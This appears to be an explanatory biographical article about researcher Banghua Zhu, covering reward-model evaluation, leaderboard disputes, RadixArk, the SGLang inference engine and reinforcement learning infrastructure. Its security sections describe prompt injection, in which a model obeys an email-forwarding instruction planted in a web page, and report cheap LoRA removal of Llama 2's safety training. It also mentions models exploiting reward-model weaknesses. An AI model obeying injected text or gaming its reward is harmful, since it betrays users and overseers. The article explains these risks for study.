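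*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models that score well on benchmarks lead to good language models. Zhu is seventh of the nine authors. The paper's new benchmark combines 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena with 2,555 prompts that have checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming problems, and 32 responses to each prompt. A reward model that picks from more responses should find a correct one more often, but it also has more chances to pick a wrong one that it overrates. On the programming problems, many reward models got worse once the number of responses passed a certain point, which is reward overoptimization without any training.

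They then tested nine reward models by using each to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The original Llama model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model ranked them. The researchers used DPO to train each copy to prefer the top-ranked response to another taken from a random place in the ranking. They put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena under uninformative names for six days in September 2024 and collected 12,190 votes, including votes on unaltered models for comparison.

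| Reward model used in training | Accuracy on checkable answers | Arena score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| None (unaltered Llama) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 61% | 1172 |

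Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement, including by far the largest. The best one raised Llama's score by 38 points, enough to beat the unaltered version about 55% of the time. It also brought an 8-billion-parameter model within 12 points of the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

Accuracy on individual human votes was the best predictor of these scores, with a correlation of 77%. A reward model's ability to reproduce the overall ranking of language models predicted almost nothing. Among these strong reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results. A reward model's scores in its weaker subject areas tended to be better predictors than its average score, and the correlation reached 80% when Frick and colleagues gave those areas more weight. They suggest that a language model in training will exploit any area where its reward model is weak. Zhu's theory gives a similar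 reason for caution about responses that the data barely cover.

The 77% correlation is uncertain. It is based on only nine reward models, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20% to 95%, and the researchers compared many measures before finding the best one. They acknowledge that they tested a single base model and only DPO, which trains on a fixed set of responses, so the results might differ with PPO.

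The two winning reward models were also Nexusflow's own. Frick, Jiao and Zhu had all worked on Athene. The voters didn't know which model was which, and all nine reward models worked from the same prompts, so it isn't obvious how this could have biased the result. The margins of error for the top three overlap, though, and an independent replication would be useful.

### The dispute over the leaderboard

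The same people often built the models and the rankings. Chiang, first author on the Chatbot Arena paper, helped develop Starling-beta, and Li, first author on Arena-Hard-Auto, worked on Athene-70B. Nexusflow then advertised Athene-V2 by citing its ranking on Chatbot Arena. Anonymous voting makes it hard to favour a friend's model directly, but a ranking can be unfair in other ways.

Shivalika Singh and colleagues set out several of these in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). The authors came from universities, research institutes and Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score, and that Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the Arena, while 83 open models together had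 received about 30%.

Such data can be valuable to a developer. In one of their experiments, adding Arena data to a model's training more than doubled its win rate on Arena-Hard, the benchmark Nexusflow had used to present Athene-70B. A model judged that test, so human voters might have noticed a smaller difference.

The operators, who had by then turned the project into a company called LMArena, replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading statements. They argued that any developer could submit models for testing, and that it was not unfair if some chose to submit more than others. They also saw no point in publishing scores for models that the public could not try.

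This is a reasonable answer to the charge of favouritism, but it doesn't account for luck. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions, each with a margin of error of 10 points, about the same as in the reward-model study. On average, the highest score will be about 10 points too high. New votes after the release will gradually correct it, but the company can announce its rank on the first day.

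## What has he done since Nexusflow, and what has he said about AI?

At the end of June 2025, Zhu announced on X that he had joined Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. According to Jiang's report on the post, he became a principal research scientist on the Nemotron team, which builds AI agents for businesses. Jiao announced his own move to Nvidia at the same time. zhangxinyue reports that Jian Zhang, Nexusflow's chief technology officer, became a director of applied research there. zhangxinyue also calls Zhu "Chief Research Scientist", but the title Jiang gives is more likely to be right because it comes from Zhu himself.

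It is less clear whether Nvidia also bought Nexusflow. zhangxinyue wrote in June 2025 that Nvidia "appears to have quietly acquired" the company. By November 2026, 凤凰网's *盛颖创办RadixArk，江西女生撑起25亿估值* (2026), a Chinese profile of Zhu's later co-founder, stated the purchase as fact. Neither account gives a price or names anyone who confirmed the sale, and Zhu says on his homepage only that he co-founded Nexusflow. Either a purchase or a group hire would explain why three of Nexusflow's leaders moved to Nvidia together.

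The start date of his post at the University of Washington is also uncertain. Jiang gives September 2024, citing Zhu's LinkedIn profile, while the UW ECE page gives autumn 2025. In April 2026, his homepage still described him as an "incoming" assistant professor. The biography on the department's page also calls him "incoming", although the heading above it calls him an assistant professor. New faculty sometimes accept a post a year or more before they take it up, which could explain the earliest date. According to his homepage, he leads the Foundation Model and Reinforcement Learning Research Lab at the university.

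### RadixArk

By April 2026 Zhu had left Nvidia, after ten months at most, to become chief technology officer of RadixArk. Its chief executive, Ying Sheng, left Elon Musk's xAI in July 2025 to work on SGLang full time. According to 凤凰网, she was then two months short of receiving her first year's shares.

*Project SGLang Spins Out As RadixArk With $400M Valuation*, a press report from early 2026, relied on unnamed people familiar with RadixArk and could not confirm the size of its funding round. In May, the company announced $100 million in seed funding at a $400 million valuation. That valuation includes the new money, so the investors bought about a quarter of the company.

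The venture firm Accel led the round. The other investors included Nvidia's venture arm, its rival AMD, and the chief executives of Intel and Broadcom. Chip companies have a reason to support SGLang, because a chip is easier to sell if popular models already run well on it.

Some accounts wrongly credit Zhu with creating SGLang. The mistake is easy to make because the launch announcement's subtitle says that the "creators and core maintainers of SGLang" founded the company. The announcement later says that "Sheng and others" created SGLang in 2023. The paper that introduced the software lists Lianmin Zheng first and Sheng last, and does not list Zhu. He co-founded the company that now pays for much of the work on SGLang.

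Other organizations are also involved in SGLang. The project's documentation names the non-profit LMSYS as its host, and Lockwood (2026), in *SGLang*, describes it as a collaboration between five universities. LMSYS also presented the first SGLang summit in November 2026, with RadixArk as one of many sponsors. Zhou and Fang (2026), in *Our Investment in RadixArk*, describe Accel's plan for RadixArk to first develop SGLang and Miles, its open-source software for reinforcement learning, and later sell products for training and running models. The team behind vLLM, the other leading open inference engine, has started a competing company with a large seed round.

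### What an inference engine does

An inference engine is software that runs a trained model to generate text quickly on many chips. For every token it reads, a language model computes numbers that it reuses to produce later tokens. The engine keeps these numbers in memory, in a store called the KV cache. A simple engine discards them when a request ends, so it has to recompute them if the next request starts with the same text.

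SGLang avoids this with a technique called RadixAttention. It stores the cached numbers in a tree where texts that begin the same way share a branch. When a request arrives, the engine follows the tree for as long as the text matches and computes only the rest. If memory runs out, it drops the least recently used branches.

Suppose an AI agent sends 50 requests, each with the same 2,000-token description of its tools followed by 100 new tokens. The engine has to process 105,000 tokens without reuse, but only 7,000 if it processes the description once and then the 50 new parts. Reuse doesn't help if every request starts differently, and it doesn't reduce the work of generating the answers.

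vLLM became known for a different technique, PagedAttention, which divides the cache into small blocks so that the engine doesn't reserve memory it may never use. vLLM can now reuse shared beginnings too, so the two engines are more alike than the names of their techniques suggest. RadixArk calls SGLang the fastest open engine. Clyburn (2026), in *vLLM vs. SGLang*, treats the choice as one that depends on the workload, which is more useful advice, although his employer, Red Hat, has invested heavily in vLLM.

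Zhu had worked on this kind of software before. S-LoRA, a 2023 system that he lists among his past projects, serves many customised versions of one model. Sheng was the first author of the S-LoRA paper and Zhu was the eighth of twelve, so the two had collaborated well before they founded RadixArk.

LoRA customises a model by training a small add-on, called an adapter, without changing the original weights. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes, so a thousand full copies would need 14,000 gigabytes. If each adapter is 1% of the model's size, a thousand adapters and one copy of the model need about 154 gigabytes. S-LoRA keeps the adapters in the computer's main memory and moves them to the GPU, the chip that runs the model, only when a request needs them. It also processes requests for different adapters together, so they share the underlying model's computation. The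 paper reported up to four times the throughput of vLLM, which then had only basic support for adapters.

### Why reinforcement learning needs a fast engine

Starling and Athene, the chat models Zhu had helped build, both went through reinforcement learning or something close to it. In such a run the model has to write a great many responses, and an ordinary training program is slow at writing. Developers therefore use an inference engine for that part. With RadixArk's software, one round of training looks like this:

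| Step | What happens | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | The current model writes several responses to each prompt | SGLang |
| Score | A reward model or an automatic check gives each response a number | A scorer that Miles calls |
| Update | Training makes high-scoring responses more likely | A trainer that Miles runs |
| Synchronise | The engine receives the new weights | Miles, which sends them to SGLang |

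Generation often takes most of the time. If it accounts for 80% of each round, doubling the engine's speed shortens the round by 40%, while doubling the trainer's speed shortens it by only 10%. RadixAttention helps because the responses to one prompt all start with the same text. But a reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens after a short prompt, and the engine still has to produce each one.

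The engine and the trainer may also share GPUs. pillumina's *RL训推显存管理优化*, a blog post about using SGLang with a different training framework, describes how this complicates memory management. Each program needs memory for its own copy of the model, and the trainer needs much more for its calculations.

A less obvious problem is that the two programs can give slightly different probabilities for the same token. They have the same weights, but they do the arithmetic in different orders and round differently. Over a long response the differences add up. If the logarithm of each token's probability is off by about 0.01 at random, then over 10,000 tokens the total is typically off by about 1. The trainer's probability for the whole response then differs from the engine's by a factor of about 2.7.

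This matters because the usual update assumes that the responses came from the model being trained. If they came from a slightly different one, the update can move the model in the wrong direction, and some runs collapse. The model is in effect learning from another policy's data, as in the offline reinforcement learning Zhu had studied, but here the gap between the two policies is normally much smaller and fresh data arrive in every round.

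Miles began as a modified copy of slime, the framework behind the Chinese GLM models. It has several ways to deal with the mismatch. One is to use matching numerical routines in the engine and the trainer, so that they compute identical probabilities. Another is to weight each token by the trainer's probability divided by the engine's, with a cap on extreme values.

Mixture-of-experts models need an extra step because they send each token through a few of many sub-networks, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones. Miles can record which sub-networks the engine used and make the trainer use the same ones.

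Less precise arithmetic makes generation faster but increases the rounding differences. Starting the next responses before the update has finished keeps the chips busy, but those responses then come from an older version of the model. Developers still mostly find out by trying how much mismatch a run can tolerate. At Nvidia's developer conference in March 2026, Zhu gave a technical talk and participants in a training lab ran SGLang inside a Miles loop, according to LMSYS's *Highlights of SGLang at NVIDIA GTC 2026* (2026).

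### His case for open infrastructure

When he joined Nvidia, Zhu wrote that he would work on evaluation, agents, "better AI infrastructure" and post-training, which is the training a language model receives after its initial training on large amounts of text. He said that he would strongly emphasize collaboration with developers and academia, and that the team was committed to releasing its work openly. On his homepage, he now says that RadixArk is "bringing frontier-level AI infrastructure to everyone" and that its team believes "deeply in building in the open".

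RadixArk argues in its announcement that only a handful of companies have the best software for training and running models. Everyone else has to build their own, often with too few engineers, and much of that effort goes into solving the same problems again. The company says shared software would reduce this waste and let companies keep control of their own models.

Demand for such software is growing. Clyburn reports that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, handled almost 80% of production tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway in September 2026. The gateway is one service that gives developers access to many models, and its figures exclude traffic sent directly to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so the market-wide share may be much lower.

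In 钛媒体's *“榨”出硅的极限* (2026), a Chinese-language report on getting more out of GPUs, Zhu also said he expects demand for inference to keep rising as people find new uses for models and the models become more capable. He said GPUs were already hard to find and every company was short of them.

If chips are scarce, using them better is worth a lot. 钛媒体 cites a Carnegie Mellon study that monitored 756 GPUs in a university cluster for 31 days and found that they spent nearly 20% of their running time waiting. Eliminating all of that waiting would raise output by about a quarter. 钛媒体 also gives an example in which better software raises the use of a $4 million rack from 50% to 90%. It likens this to getting another rack for free, though the gain would equal only four-fifths of a rack at 50% use. RadixArk has an interest in such figures, but the basic argument is sound, and software can be changed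 much faster than a data centre.

Zhu's views on training methods are easiest to find in *Post-training of LLMs*, a short course for DeepLearning.AI, computer scientist Andrew Ng's education company. It covers three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers, which the course recommends for introducing a new behaviour quickly. Students use DPO to change the name a chat model gives for itself. For online reinforcement learning, they have a small model attempt mathematics problems and reward the correct answers.

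Zhu teaches that online reinforcement learning is the hardest of the three to set up and depends on a well-designed reward, but is less likely to damage the model's other abilities. He says this is because the model learns from its own responses, so training adjusts what it already does. Training on example answers from elsewhere can pull the model towards an unfamiliar way of writing and cause changes unrelated to the task.

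Later research supports him. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that online reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning when both reached the same performance on the new task. Models forgot more the further they moved from the original model, as measured by KL divergence on the new task.

### Security and watermarks

In *Generative AI Security: Challenges and Countermeasures* (2024), Zhu, Norman Mu, Jiao and the Berkeley security researcher David Wagner sort the security risks of generative AI into three groups. A model can be the target of an attack, such as a jailbreak. People can trust it too much, for instance by running insecure code it wrote. And criminals can use it to write convincing phishing emails or malicious software.

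They argue that the usual defences don't transfer well to language models. A conventional program can separate commands from data, so that text entered in a form never runs as code, but a language model receives both as text. If it reads a web page containing the words "forward the user's emails to this address", it may follow that instruction. The paper proposes research on an "AI firewall" that would check a model's inputs and outputs, and on versions that would also monitor its internal activity. It is a short research agenda and doesn't test any of these ideas.

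It also suggests watermarking AI-generated text, which Zhu had already studied mathematically. *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking* (2023), by Baihe Huang, Hanlin Zhu, Banghua Zhu and colleagues, analyzes how reliably one can detect a watermark that doesn't change the probabilities of the model's responses.

In their framework, a secret key determines a set of texts that the detector will flag, and the model's response depends on the same key. A person who writes without the key should set off the detector with probability at most α, whatever they write, so any particular text x can be in the flagged set at most a fraction α of the time. The model produces x with probability p(x). The chance that it produces x and the detector flags it can't exceed either number, so

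chance of detection ≤ sum over all x of min(p(x), α).

The paper shows that a watermark can reach this limit. With α = 1% and a thousand equally likely responses, each p(x) is 0.1%, and the detector can catch every one. But if the model gives one answer 90% of the time, as it might when asked for the capital of France, the detector must miss at least 89% of responses.

Longer texts offer more choices, and the number of tokens needed for detection grows like (1/h)·log(1/h), where h is the average entropy per token, a measure of how unpredictable the model's choices are. Earlier methods needed about 1/h². At h = 0.01, ignoring constants, the number falls from 10,000 tokens to about 460. The result assumes that tokens are independent, which they aren't in real text, so these numbers show how much room there was for improvement rather than how well a real detector would work. The paper also works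 out the best possible detection when users may edit the text in specified ways.

### Does open software make misuse easier?

Watermarks and AI firewalls work when a company runs the model and controls what passes through it. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can leave both out, and can also remove the model's safety training. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used LoRA to remove the safety training from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 chat model, with one GPU and less than $200. The altered model refused only about 1% of harmful requests in their tests. Better open tools for training and running models make this easier, and nobody can withdraw the tools once they are public.

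Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues gave the best-known reply in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argue for assessing marginal risk, meaning how much more harm people can do with an open model than with closed models, search engines and other existing technology. For many kinds of misuse, they found too little evidence to estimate it. Open models have become far more capable since then, so the paper's assessments of particular dangers are out of date, but marginal risk is still the right thing to assess.

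Applying it to SGLang and Miles gives a mixed result. The software adds little for someone who wants a model to stop refusing, since that was already cheap in 2023. It could add more for a group that wanted to train a large model to break into computer systems, because reinforcement learning on that scale takes engineering skill that few people have, and Miles supplies some of it for free. It could also help university researchers who want to study how such training goes wrong, and they probably far outnumber the attackers. An attacker would also still need a large number of GPUs, which Zhu himself says are hard to get.
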